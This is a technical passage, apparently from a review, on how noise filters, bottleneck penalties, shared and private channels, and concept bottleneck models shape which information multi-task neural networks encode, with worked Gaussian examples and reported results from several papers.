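The learned filter is therefore graded, and the weight λ sets how important a coordinate must be to pass through. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues say that how closely the method approximates an on/off filter depends on this weighting. If an answer did not depend on a coordinate at all, σ would grow without limit and the loss would have no minimum. In practice, they explain, a decoder's output always depends at least slightly on a noisy coordinate, so very large noise eventually harms its predictions enough to stop the growth. They judge whether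 σ is large by comparing it with the coordinate's spread over the training data, which is not a term in the filter loss.

### Charged particles

The first test used pairs of particles with varying masses m₁ and m₂ and charges q₁ and q₂. For each particle, the encoder received two series of positions, one recorded after a reference mass struck the particle and the other as the particle moved in the electric field of a reference charge.

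Four decoders then predicted the angles of shots that send a particle into a hole. Decoders 1 and 2 predicted the angle at which a projectile of known speed must hit particle 1 or particle 2 to lift it off the table and land it in the hole. This angle depends only on the mass of the particle being hit. Decoder 3 predicted the angle, in the plane of the table, at which the projectile must hit particle 1 so that it rolls into the hole while particle 2, held in place, attracts or repels it. Decoder 4 did the same with the particles swapped.

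The network learned three coordinates. One rose linearly with m₁, another rose linearly with m₂, and the third roughly followed the product q₁·q₂, which determines the strength of the electric force between the particles. The filters sent m₁ to decoders 1 and 3, m₂ to decoders 2 and 4, and the product of the charges to decoders 3 and 4, for a total of six transmissions. Storing the charges separately would have required a fourth coordinate and eight transmissions, so storing the product was more efficient.

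Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues then replaced the single encoder with two, each of which received the measurements of only one particle. This network learned four coordinates, one for each mass and one for each charge. The decoders still needed only the product of the charges, but neither encoder could compute it without information about both particles. The communication penalty alone had led the single encoder to merge the charges, so the network separated them here because its designers had divided the measurements.

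The masses were not hard to find in this experiment, because a particle's motion after the first collision depends on its mass and not on its charge. Part of the encoder's input therefore already isolated each mass. To check the result, the physicists plotted the coordinates against the masses with both charges held at 0.5, and against the charges with both masses held at 5. These plots show that the mass coordinates do not respond to the charges at that one pair of masses, but they do not cover other combinations.

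### Qubits

A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, such as the spin of an electron. Three numbers, the Bloch components x, y and z, give the probabilities of every measurement on a single qubit. A pair of qubits takes 15 numbers, because the correlations between the two also matter. (The state of the pair is a 4×4 matrix with 16 free real numbers, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes one of them.)

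In the second test, the encoder received the probabilities of 75 randomly chosen measurements on a pair of qubits. One decoder had to predict measurements on the first qubit, another on the second, and a third joint measurements on both. Each decoder also received a question describing the measurement to predict. In the 2020 version by Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, the code had 20 coordinates, of which the network used 15. In their 2022 version, the code had 75 coordinates and the global filter removed 60, again leaving the 15 that quantum theory requires.

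The two decoders for single qubits received three coordinates each, with no overlap, and the decoder for joint measurements received all 15. The network thus learned how many numbers each task needs and encoded the two qubits separately. But each of a qubit's three coordinates held a combination of x, y and z, which does not increase the penalty as long as the same decoder needs all three. The code is therefore separated into blocks but not disentangled within them.

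The published plots do not settle whether the code separates single-qubit quantities from correlations, because they show only the six coordinates for the single qubits. The other nine coordinates go only to the decoder for joint measurements, which also receives the first six. Some of the nine could also hold information about a single qubit without changing the number of transmissions. The physicists do not expect the method to scale to the general problem of reconstructing quantum states, and suggest it for cases where somebody needs only part of the system.

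### A grid with three agents

The third test used behaviour instead of physical predictions. Three agents learned by trial and error to find a reward in a 12×12×12 grid. Each agent could move in every direction, but its reward always lay in one plane through its starting point: x–y for the first agent, y–z for the second and x–z for the third. A well-trained agent therefore needs only two of its three position coordinates.

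Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues then trained one encoder with three decoders. Each decoder had to predict how much reward one of the trained agents could expect from a given position and move. The global filter blocked five of the network's eight coordinates. Of the remaining three, one responded to x, one to y and one to z, and each decoder received only the two that its agent needed.

The overlap between tasks matters because two decoders need x, each together with a different second factor. If a coordinate mixed x with y, the decoder for the x–z plane would need a third coordinate to remove the y. With only three coordinates available, storing each factor separately is therefore most efficient.

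The encoder could have lowered the penalty further by encoding two positions in one coordinate, since 12 × 12 positions give only 144 values. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues mention this possibility and say that it does not occur in practice when the number of states is large enough. The input was the agent's position in the grid, so this experiment tests whether the filters keep known factors apart and provides less evidence about finding them in a complicated signal.

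Even when each coordinate stored one position, the network stored x and z nonlinearly, in a way that reflected where the rewards were. The rewards lay at 6 along the x and z directions, near the middle of the grid, and at 11 along y, near the edge. Someone who knows only that a coordinate stores x could therefore mispredict the effect of changing that coordinate. The physicists see an advantage in the nonlinearity, because the shape of the curve may reveal something about the hidden reward.

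### How the physicists chose and read the codes

Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues say that finding such codes generally takes several rounds of adjusting the weights in the loss and other settings. They recommend keeping the network that separates the most coordinates while still predicting well, which can be judged from the filters and the prediction error. This is an advantage over the β-VAE, where choosing β required labelled factors or a person's judgement of the pictures. However, if networks are selected for separation, their codes can show only that the method can separate factors, not how often it does.

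If the noise reliably indicates what gets through, the filters show which decoder receives a coordinate, but not what the coordinate represents. In all three experiments, the physicists interpreted the coordinates by comparing them with variables they already knew or suspected, such as the masses or the positions in the grid, and they identified no quantity that was new to them. They acknowledge relying on these comparisons, and add that their codes were small and simple enough to interpret by hand, while more complex problems may need further methods.

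### An independent test with three tanks

Steude, Windmann and Niggemann (2021), in *Learning Physical Concepts in CPS*, tried the method on a simulated industrial cyber-physical system (CPS), which is machinery that software monitors and controls. Three connected tanks exchange liquid through valves, and pumps feed the first and the third. The simulation produced 10,000 series of 50 time steps each, which differed in four hidden quantities: the two inflows and the settings of the two valves between the tanks.

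Steude and colleagues first trained a β-VAE with five coordinates. It reproduced the series very well and left one coordinate almost unused, as one would hope with four factors. Three coordinates each correlated clearly with one hidden quantity, but the researchers found no clear separation overall.

For the communicating agents, Steude and colleagues added four questions to the data. Two were about how long the first or third tank would take to fill with all valves closed. The other two were about how long the system would take to drain with all valves open if the first or second tank was full. With these tasks, the coordinates correlated much more strongly with the hidden quantities. They judged this from scatter plots and gave no numerical score.

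Steude and colleagues had expected the improvement, because the questions and answers amount to labels. The two filling questions are especially close to labels. When the valves are closed, the filling time depends only on the inflow, so the correct answer reveals that hidden factor almost directly. They call the need for such data the major drawback of the method, since operators of real plants can rarely run the experiments needed to collect it.

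The comparison also changes two things at once. The communicating agents had both the answers and the noise filters, and the β-VAE had neither. Finding out what the filters contribute would require training the same encoder and decoders on the same questions without the filters.

### What the tasks achieve without a filter

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove that several tasks can force a network to represent the underlying factors even without a penalty on its code. In their setting, a network receives a stream of noisy observations of a hidden point, distorted by an unknown nonlinear function. For each task, it must give the probability that the point lies on one side of a boundary, which is a straight line if there are two factors.

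The proof uses the fact that a correct probability indicates how far the point is from the boundary. If the network is almost certain of the side, the point is probably far from the boundary, and if it gives even odds, its best estimate of the point lies on the boundary. Distances to enough boundaries in different directions determine the estimate. An optimal network must therefore encode the estimate internally, provided that there are at least as many tasks as factors and that the boundaries' directions span the factor space. With the usual output functions, a weighted sum of the internal code's coordinates approximately recovers each factor. The argument needs noise in the observations, because without it the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 1, whatever the distance.

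If there are many more tasks than factors and the boundaries are placed randomly, the theorem also implies that the directions representing different factors are orthogonal. Vafidis and colleagues call such a code disentangled, but their definition allows a single coordinate to mix several factors. For example, the code (m+q, m−q) for mass m and charge q meets the definition, because half the sum of the coordinates gives the mass, half the difference gives the charge, and the two directions are orthogonal. In the networks they trained, single coordinates responded to mixtures of factors. To inspect such a code, a person must first find the directions that represent the factors, which usually requires examples whose factors are known.

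So the tasks can ensure that the factors are present and easy to extract, but something else has to align them with the coordinates. Limiting how many coordinates each task uses might do this. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves that such a limit on each task's predictor can lead to disentanglement, and reports disentangled codes on tasks built from the 3D Shapes images. The reasoning behind the communicating agents is similar, but the theorem does not cover nonlinear predictors, such as the physicists' decoder networks.

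A hard limit on the form of the code can also separate the factors. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, study factors that take one of several categories, such as an object's colour. Their encoder ends in groups of coordinates, and in each group the largest coordinate becomes 1 and the others become 0. If there are as many groups as factors, and each group has as many coordinates as its factor has categories, the number of possible codes equals the number of possible combinations of categories.

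The amount of room in each group does not by itself prevent the code from mixing factors. Suppose two factors a and b are each 0 or 1. One group could store a, and the other could store whether a and b are equal. This code keeps all the information about both factors, but no weighted sum of its coordinates gives b, because whether "equal" means b = 0 or b = 1 depends on a. Gutheil and colleagues place only a single layer of weighted sums between the code and the answers. They assume that the tasks are also weighted sums of the factors' categories, passed through a standard output function. They prove that if the tasks are varied enough and the network solves all of them perfectly, each coordinate must stand for one category of one factor, with only the order of the factors and of their categories left undetermined.

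Picking a winner raises the same training problem as an on/off filter. Replacing it with a smooth approximation did not work, because the groups then converged on blurred outputs with no clear winner. Gutheil and colleagues kept the hard choice when computing the answers, added random noise to the competing values, and used the slopes of a smooth version to adjust the network. In a test with five factors of five categories each, a random nonlinear network scrambled the factors into 70 input numbers, and the encoder had to support 30 tasks. Three of five training runs solved the tasks perfectly, as the theorem requires. The other two did not, even though the designers had matched the groups exactly to the number of factors and categories. For most real data, nobody knows those numbers in advance.

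## Where to put the limit when several tasks share one encoder

In the physicists' design, the penalty grows with the amount of information each decoder receives. A designer can also limit the shared code, or give the tasks a common channel and private ones. The choice affects what is lost through compression and what a person can learn from the trained network.

Suppose that one decoder must report a particle's mass and charge, and another its mass and starting position. With the values of the earlier example, the mass takes 2 bits, the charge 1 and the position 3. A limit on the shared code counts these 6 bits once. A limit on what each decoder receives counts the mass twice, giving 3 bits for the first decoder and 5 for the second, or 8 in total. With channels, both decoders can read the mass from a common channel, while each reads its other quantity from a private one. The designer sets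 a separate penalty for the common channel.

### One limit on the whole code

The simplest design is that of *Multi-Task Variational Information Bottleneck*. The encoder produces one noisy code, every decoder receives all of it, and training minimises

Σₖ [ Eₖ/uₖ² + log uₖ ] + β · KL( p(t|x) ‖ r(t) ).

Eₖ is the cross-entropy of task k, which is low when the decoder gives the correct answer a high probability. The loss includes the bottleneck penalty, with weight β, once, however many tasks there are. The learned number uₖ sets how much the errors of task k count and is unrelated to noise in the code. For a given Eₖ, the loss is lowest at uₖ² = 2Eₖ, which gives the task a weight of 1/(2Eₖ). A task with a cross-entropy of 0.1 has weight 5, and one with 0.5 has weight 1. Other things being equal, a larger β will therefore remove information about the harder task first.

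The penalty on a coordinate is the same whether one decoder uses it or all of them do. A person can estimate how much information each coordinate carries by comparing its signal and noise, but this does not show which tasks use it. That requires testing the decoders, for instance by scrambling one coordinate at a time and recording which tasks lose accuracy. As in the β-VAE, the rate penalty itself does not favour storing different factors in separate coordinates, though the encoder's independent noise may.

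The tests used 256 coordinates and β = 0.001. Average accuracy was 94.35% on pairs of overlapping handwritten digits, 85.37% on overlapping pictures of clothes and 74.18% on photographs of faces, similar to that of networks without a bottleneck. On pictures altered to mislead the classifiers, the bottleneck network kept more of its accuracy than two other multi-task networks did. These results support using the bottleneck as a defence against such attacks, but they do not show whether the information for different tasks ended up in different coordinates.

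### A filter for each task

Machado de Freitas and colleagues leave the shared code T unlimited and put the limit on the copy that each task receives. The copy for task j is

Wⱼ = T + Nⱼ,

where Nⱼ is Gaussian noise with a learned variance for each coordinate. Training aims to minimise

Σⱼ [ H(Yⱼ|Wⱼ) + β · I(X;Wⱼ) ],

and in practice minimises an upper bound on each term. H(Yⱼ|Wⱼ) is the uncertainty about the right answer that remains once the decoder has its copy. The other term is the rate of that copy, so in the particle example the mass costs 2 bits for each decoder. Unlike the physicists' filter loss, this rate takes the scale of the signal into account, and the encoder cannot lower it by enlarging a coordinate and its noise together.

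Given the scale of the signal, a person can use the learned variances to see which coordinates each task can use, without studying the decoders. The variances describe only the filtered copies, however. The shared code T may still contain the whole input, because the encoder adds no noise and a coordinate that every filter blocks adds nothing to the penalty. Someone could therefore find a sensitive detail in T even if no task received it.

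### The Gaussian case

The uncertainty H(Y|W) equals H(Y) − I(Y;W), and training cannot change H(Y). Each task's share of the objective therefore amounts to minimising

−I(Y;W) + β · I(X;W).

For Gaussian inputs and targets, the best filter has an exact formula, which one coordinate is enough to derive. Let the coordinate have variance 1, and let λ be the variance that remains once the target is known. A small λ means that the target and the coordinate are closely related, and λ = 1 means that they are unrelated. The filter adds noise of variance s, which brings the total variance to 1 + s, or to λ + s once the target is known. The earlier formula for a noisy channel then gives

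I(X;W) = ½ · log₂ [ (1 + s) / s ],

I(Y;W) = ½ · log₂ [ (1 + s) / (λ + s) ].

More noise lowers both quantities. The best s is the point at which a little more noise would cost as much in prediction as it saved in rate. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero and cancelling common factors gives

(1 − λ) / (λ + s) = β / s, and therefore s = βλ / (1 − λ − β).

If β is 1 − λ or more, no positive s solves the equation. The objective then keeps falling as the noise grows, so the best filter blocks the coordinate completely.

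Suppose the input consists of two independent numbers X₁ and X₂, each with variance 1, and the target of task j is Xⱼ plus noise of variance 0.25. Then λ = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for a task's own coordinate and λ = 1 for the other, so the filter noise on the other coordinate is infinite at any positive β. At β = 0.4, the noise variance on the task's own coordinate is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2. The decoder receives ½ · log₂ 6 = 1.29 bits, which include 0.79 of the 1.16 bits that the input could provide about the target. The shared code can store X₁ and X₂ themselves. Filter 1 then has noise variances 0.2 and infinity, filter 2 has infinity and 0.2, and the penalty counts a total of 2.58 bits.

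The table shows how β changes the filter on a task's own coordinate.

| β | Noise variance | Bits received | Bits about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 4.31 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 2.58 | 1.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 or more | infinite | 0 | 0 |

Machado de Freitas and colleagues take the general formula from earlier work on Gaussian bottlenecks. They print the condition for blocking a coordinate as β > 1/(1−λ), but their own formula gives β > 1−λ. The printed value comes from the 1999 convention for β, under which a coordinate gets through only when β is above 1/(1−λ). They also list the input's directions in descending order of λ and build the code from the "dominant" ones. This works only if the dominant directions are those with the smallest λ, which are the informative ones.

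With these corrections, the argument supports their conclusion. An optimal shared code gives each of two tasks its own block of coordinates if the tasks depend on different directions of the input, β is large enough to exclude the other directions, and the code has enough coordinates. If the tasks share a direction, one coordinate can serve both.

However, the blocks correspond to tasks, and tasks need not correspond to independent factors. Suppose the target of task 2 depends on (X₁+X₂)/√2 instead of X₂. An optimal code can then store X₁ in one coordinate and (X₁+X₂)/√2 in the other, with each filter passing one of them for the same penalty as before. The filters correctly show that task 1 does not receive the second coordinate. But that coordinate carries half a bit about X₁, so it would be wrong to conclude that it has nothing to do with task 1's factor.

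### What the filters recovered

To test whether the filters reveal related tasks, Machado de Freitas and colleagues built Grouped-MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits. Each task covers a few digits. The task [2, 9, 4], for example, is to say whether a picture shows a 2, a 9, a 4 or none of them. Tasks with more digits in common should need more of the same information. They measured the difference between two tasks by summing, over all coordinates, the absolute difference between the logarithms of the tasks' noise variances.

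In one network with four coordinates, the tasks [2, 9, 4] and [2, 9, 0] both had little noise on coordinates 0 and 2 and a lot on 1 and 3. The tasks [8, 7, 3] and [8, 7, 5] had the opposite pattern, so the filters grouped the four tasks into the two expected pairs.

The experiment with the three tanks did not show what the filters contribute beyond the tasks themselves. Machado de Freitas and colleagues came closer to an answer by training a control network with the same tasks and architecture but fixed noise, with a variance of about 2.7 on every coordinate for every task. They then froze its encoder, made the noise variances learnable and trained them together with the decoders. If the frozen code already kept the pairs apart, the new filters could reveal it.

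They ran 50 trials with different digits. A trial succeeded if every difference between tasks from different pairs was larger than every difference within a pair.

| β | Success with learned filters | Success with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 32% |

The learned filters made a large difference at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 the gap was six trials out of 50, which could be chance. Machado de Freitas and colleagues consider the success rate high even with fixed noise, and infer that the encoder can keep the tasks apart without learned filters. The 56% rate supports that inference, but the 32% rate does not, because four tasks can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a method that always formed two tight pairs at random would be right a third of the time.

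Among the β values 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, related tasks formed clusters only at 0.01 and 0.1, where average accuracy fell by at least 9.3%. In another experiment with more tasks and eight coordinates, the clusters were visible in most cases, but average accuracy was only about 70%.

The Gaussian formula suggests why intermediate values of β work best. Suppose task 1 has a second, weak target that depends on X₂, with λ = 0.95 for that coordinate. Its filter blocks X₂ only once β reaches 0.05, and X₁ as well once β reaches 0.8, so the two tasks look separate only between these values. Recognising a 2 probably relies slightly on most features that help recognise an 8, so a very mild penalty would let nearly everything through to every task.

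Machado de Freitas and colleagues also compared their filters with their own version of the single bottleneck. The network classified photographs of faces from the Multi-Task Facial Landmark data set (MTFL) by the person's gender, whether they were smiling, whether they wore glasses, and the pose of their head. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Gender | Smile | Glasses | Head pose |
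|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.4 | 68.9 | 95.2 | 68.6 |
| Filters, β = 0 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 93.3 | 69.9 |
| Filters, β = 0.0001 | 75.1 | 66.4 | 94.3 | 69.6 |
| Filters, β = 0.1 | 55.0 | 52.9 | 90.4 | 59.8 |
| Single bottleneck, β = 0.0001 | 77.3 | 70.1 | 94.5 | 69.6 |
| Single bottleneck, β = 0.1 | 40.8 | 52.2 | 90.4 | 59.8 |

They write that a mild penalty improves generalisation, but with filters at β = 0.0001, only head pose did better than without noise. At β = 0.1, gender accuracy had fallen from 77.8% to 55.0%. Both designs ended at 90.4% for glasses and 59.8% for head pose, as one would expect if the decoders received almost no information and always gave the most common answer.

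On MultiMNIST, where each picture contains two overlapping digits, raising β from 0 to 0.1 reduced accuracy less with the filters than with the single bottleneck. With the filters, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.6% for one digit and from 86.6% to 85.9% for the other. With the single bottleneck, it fell from 87.1% to 80.5% and from 86.6% to 77.9%. Machado de Freitas and colleagues point out that the same β does not mean the same compression in the two designs.

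They compared accuracy on the faces and the overlapping digits, and looked for patterns in the filters only on Grouped-MNIST. There the filters showed that two tasks used the same coordinates, but not what those coordinates stood for. They write that an interpretation of individual dimensions "has so far eluded us", and they expect it to be harder still with realistic tasks. Of the three tests for a person, the content test can't yet be applied to their codes, because nobody has proposed a name for a coordinate.

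### A common channel and private channels

In 1974 Robert Gray and Aaron Wyner described a network with one sender and two receivers. A common channel reaches both receivers, and each also has a private channel. de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, turned this scheme into a neural codec, a system that compresses pictures into bits and decodes them for two vision tasks. Training minimises

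β·R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂,

where R₀ is the rate of the common channel, R₁ and R₂ are the rates of the private ones, and D₁ and D₂ are the errors on the two tasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ say how much those errors count. Here β is the price of the common channel relative to a private one, not the overall weight on compression.

At β = 1 the loss penalizes the transmit rate R₀ + R₁ + R₂, the number of bits the sender produces. At β = 2 it penalizes the receive rate 2R₀ + R₁ + R₂, which counts the common bits once for each receiver. The table gives the penalty in bits for the particle whose mass both decoders need. If the common channel is empty, each private channel must carry its own copy of the mass.

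| Content of the common channel | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The mass | 4.2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Everything | 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

At β = 1.5, the penalty is lowest when the common channel carries the mass and nothing else. At β = 1, the network could put everything on that channel without increasing the penalty, and at β = 2 it could leave the channel empty without increasing the penalty. De Andrade and colleagues likewise recommend values between 1 and 2. When the channels separate the information, a person can see which part both tasks use and which part serves only one of them. Filters also show this for each coordinate, but channels let the sender transmit the shared part only once.

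The mass is easy to share because it is a complete quantity that both decoders need. Often the targets have information in common without sharing a complete quantity. Suppose the two targets are fair coins that agree nine times in ten. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits, but the common channel must carry nothing to keep the receive rate at its minimum, and at least 0.87 bits to keep the transmit rate at its minimum. The sender can reach the minimum transmit rate by putting a hidden third coin on the common channel, which matches each target about 95% of the time, and sending the corrections privately. A person who decoded the common channel would then find a quantity that is neither task's target. De Andrade and colleagues prove that a similar gap exists when some error is allowed in the tasks, with the mutual information of the decoders' outputs lying between the two limits.

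In the codec by De Andrade and colleagues, two encoders each produce a private part and a proposal for the common part, all rounded to discrete values. The common channel keeps an entry only where the two proposals agree and sets the rest to zero. An extra loss term pulls the proposals together, but it also discourages use of the common channel. De Andrade and colleagues compensate by lowering β to 0.1 for coloured digits and to 1 for photographs. The table of penalties for the particle therefore does not directly predict what these networks will do.

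On synthetic data with a known overlap between the tasks, the penalty worked as intended. With the other settings fixed, the common channel carried 1.09 bits per pixel at β = 1, 0.37 at β = 1.5 and 0.13 at β = 2.

They then coloured handwritten digits and set one task to name the digit and the other to name the colour. When colour and digit were independent, the common channel carried less than 0.1 bit of the 18 or more that the codec transmitted. When each digit had its own colour, so that all the information was common, the private channels still carried 29% of the bits on average. When each digit had its own set of possible colours, so that only part of the information was common, the common channel carried between 5 and 11 bits, although the two answers have only 1.4 bits in common.

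For the digits, de Andrade and colleagues also checked what each channel contained by training separate networks to rebuild the picture from one channel at a time. With independent colours, the digit and the colour appeared in the expected private channels, and the common channel seemed to be empty. In the mixed case, the digit channel also yielded some colour, though often the wrong one. When the picture rebuilt from a private channel was wrong, the one rebuilt from the common channel usually seemed to be right. But such a network can guess a likely colour from the digit, so a coloured picture does not prove that the channel carried the colour.

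The tests on photographs used two larger data sets. The tasks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, were to divide the picture into labelled regions and to estimate depth. The tasks on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, were to detect objects and to locate keypoints such as a person's joints. The table compares each codec at its lowest published rate, in bits per pixel. Better codecs have higher region overlap, higher scores on the two precision measures, and lower depth error.

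| Data and codec | Transmit rate | Receive rate | Task results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, a separate code for each task | 1.63 | 1.63 | overlap 0.660, depth error 5.51 |
| Cityscapes, one code for both | 1.07 | 2.15 | overlap 0.663, depth error 5.50 |
| Cityscapes, three channels | 0.95 | 1.26 | overlap 0.662, depth error 5.50 |
| COCO, a separate code for each task | 3.22 | 3.22 | objects 0.448, keypoints 0.635 |
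| COCO, one code for both | 1.98 | 3.96 | objects 0.449, keypoints 0.638 |
| COCO, three channels | 2.33 | 2.99 | objects 0.449, keypoints 0.637 |

At about equal accuracy, three channels needed 42% fewer transmitted bits than separate codes on Cityscapes and 28% fewer on COCO. De Andrade and colleagues report a much larger average reduction of 81.58% over three vision experiments, using a measure that compares whole curves of rate against accuracy. The three channels also needed fewer bits than the single joint code on Cityscapes. An ideal joint code would never need more bits than the three channels together, so part of this difference comes from the training and the range of settings De Andrade and colleagues tried.

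The common channel carried about a third of the transmitted bits on Cityscapes and 28% on COCO. De Andrade and colleagues do not report inspecting its content on either data set, so the savings show that the tasks can share bits but not what those bits describe. These bits may describe the general look of the picture, since the codec feeds its output to already trained vision models that take ordinary photographs as input. De Andrade and colleagues attribute their high bit rates to the need to rebuild the picture for these models, possibly including the flaws left by earlier compression.

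### When the encoder does not know the task

An encoder may be trained for a known set of tasks before anyone knows which of them will be requested. De Andrade and colleagues give the example of a camera that first sends what a receiver needs to detect objects and later sends only the extra information needed to divide the picture into regions. In the particle example, three channels send 3 bits for the mass and charge, and 3 more if someone then asks for the position. Separate filtered copies send 3 bits and then 5, because they send the mass twice. A single bottleneck sends all 6 bits at the first request.

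A task unforeseen during training is harder to accommodate. Suppose the particle's record also contained its temperature, which no training task involved. A limit on the whole code penalizes keeping the temperature. With a filter for each task, the shared code may keep it without a penalty, since every filter can block it, but the loss does not reward keeping it. If the temperature survives, a designer can freeze the encoder and train a new filter and decoder, much as Machado de Freitas and colleagues did in their fixed-noise control. The three-channel codec has no channel for another task. A version with a channel for every possible group of tasks would need 7 channels for three tasks and 1,023 for ten, and de Andrade and colleagues note that this growth would require a different architecture.

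The alternative is to compress the input without regard to any task. *Model-Aware Rate-Distortion Limits for Task-Oriented Source Coding* (Enttsel and Corlay, 2026) distinguishes two strategies. In compress-and-estimate, the sender compresses the input and the receiver works out the answer. In estimate-and-compress, the sender works out the answer and transmits only that. Compress-and-estimate suits receivers that choose their task later, but it uses bits on details the task does not need. Sending only the answer is not always best either, because a firm answer omits how certain the sender was.

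In *Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks*, Miguet, Dupraz and Mary (2026) work out which coordinates an encoder drops first. An encoder trained to reconstruct its input drops the coordinates that vary least first. One trained to tell two classes apart starts with the coordinates where the classes differ least relative to the spread within each class. In one of their five-coordinate examples, the last three coordinates vary much less than the second, but each distinguishes the classes as well as the second does. The reconstructing encoder drops these three first, although together they provide more evidence about the class than the second does.

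They also tested trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A bottleneck trained on the class labels came close to their benchmark until the error fell to about 25%, while a variational autoencoder trained on reconstruction did much worse at the same rate. Part of this gap may be because the bottleneck started from a large network already trained on millions of other photographs, while the simple autoencoder did not.

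Miguet and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the autoencoders' codes, which gave a result that does not depend on that comparison. As the rate rose, the reconstructions kept improving, but classification accuracy peaked at around 30 bits and then declined. This happened with both a simple autoencoder and a much more elaborate one. Keeping more information for unknown tasks can therefore make the code harder for a later decoder to use.

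The encoder may also know the task but not which decoder will perform it. Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression*, compressed photographs of house numbers for a classifier trained only on handwritten digits. On the original photographs, this classifier was wrong 89.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training the codec to make its output resemble handwritten digits of the right class reduced the errors considerably, even though the codec had no access to the classifier. Sending the encoder's guess at the digit, which took 3.32 bits, reduced them further.

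The method became unreliable when training matched only the overall look of handwritten digits and not the look of each class. If the codec was also only loosely constrained to stay close to the photograph, matching handwriting more closely led to more errors, because the output could be a convincing digit unrelated to the one in the photograph.

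## The view that people must supply the names

Filters and channels can show which task receives a coordinate, but people still have to work out what it stands for. Other researchers start with training examples that people have labelled with properties such as "red fruit". They reserve a coordinate for each property and use the bottleneck penalty to keep all other information out of it. The labels then determine what the factors are, which the penalty and the tasks could not guarantee on their own.

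### Concept bottleneck models

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the basic design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) describes it as two networks in a row. A concept predictor turns the input into one value per concept, and a label predictor computes the answer from those values alone. For example, the model may label a picture a cherry because it detected "red fruit" and "circular fruit". The label predictor is usually very simple, often a weighted sum, so a person can trace a wrong answer back to a wrong concept. They can also correct that concept's value and rerun the label predictor, which researchers call an intervention.

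Training lowers the error in the answer and in each concept, but neither error term limits what else a coordinate encodes. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a coordinate could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

Suppose the answer depends on the particle's mass m and charge q, but only mass is a labelled concept. A network could store m + q/2 in the coordinate for mass. Rounding this number down gives the mass, so the concept error is zero, and the remainder, either 0 or 1/2, gives the charge. The coordinate labelled as mass then carries 3 bits, 2 for mass and 1 for charge.

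Leakage can add very little to the concept loss, even for a yes-or-no concept. Suppose a network gives the probability of "red wings" as 0.95 for half of the red-winged birds and 0.90 for the other half. Compared with giving 0.95 for all of them, this raises the average concept loss by 0.027 nats. The label predictor can use the difference between the two values to learn one more yes-or-no fact about the bird, which may lower its loss by as much as 0.69 nats.

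In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues documented the problem by comparing three ways to train the model, as Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues recount in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of a finished concept predictor, and in joint training both networks learn together. Independent training came closest to the intended behaviour, while the other two tended to put extra information about the input into the concepts. One would expect this if the label predictor learns to use small differences between concept values, since the true labels contain none. But under all three methods, the concepts often did not seem to depend on meaningful parts of the picture.

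### Charging for what the label does not explain

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on the information that a coordinate carries beyond its own concept. They call the result a Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model. For a coordinate Tⱼ with the label Cⱼ, the penalised quantity is

I(Tⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = I(X;Tⱼ) − I(Tⱼ;Cⱼ).

The two sides are equal because the encoder receives only the input, so the coordinate can depend on the label only through the input. The right-hand side is 3 − 2 = 1 bit for m + q/2 and zero for a coordinate that stores only m, however many bits the mass takes.

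Nobody can compute this for pictures, as with the ordinary rate, so training uses a bound. A small extra component, the representation head, predicts the coordinate from the label. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the encoder's output to this prediction. In effect, this replaces the usual bottleneck's fixed prior with one that depends on the label. The average penalty equals the leaked information plus the mismatch between the head's prediction and the true distribution of the coordinate among inputs with that label.

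For a yes-or-no concept, the head predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 around +3 for "yes" and around −3 for "no". The encoder adds noise of variance 1 too, so for an input labelled "yes" the penalty in nats is just

½ · (μ − 3)²,

where μ is the encoder's mean. Noise of this size pushes a value from one side of zero to the other only about once in 740 times, so the concept remains easy to read. Using the coordinate to signal something else is expensive. If the encoder moves the mean to 2 or 4 to send an additional bit, it incurs a penalty of 0.72 bits, and at most half a bit gets through the noise.

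The full loss adds three parts: the error in the answer, the weighted concept errors, and γ times the sum of these penalties. (Almudévar and colleagues use β for the weight on the concept errors, so γ plays the role that β has elsewhere.)

The penalty also makes interventions less arbitrary. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a sigmoid function turns each coordinate into a probability. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite coordinate, so people usually insert the 95th percentile of the coordinate's observed values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". These percentiles are arbitrary, and overwriting the coordinate also erases any other information it carried. In the minimal model, a person who wants "yes" inserts a random draw from the Gaussian around +3. If the penalty is zero, the encoder draws from the same distribution for every input with that concept, so the label predictor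 receives nothing unusual in that coordinate.

### What the penalty removed

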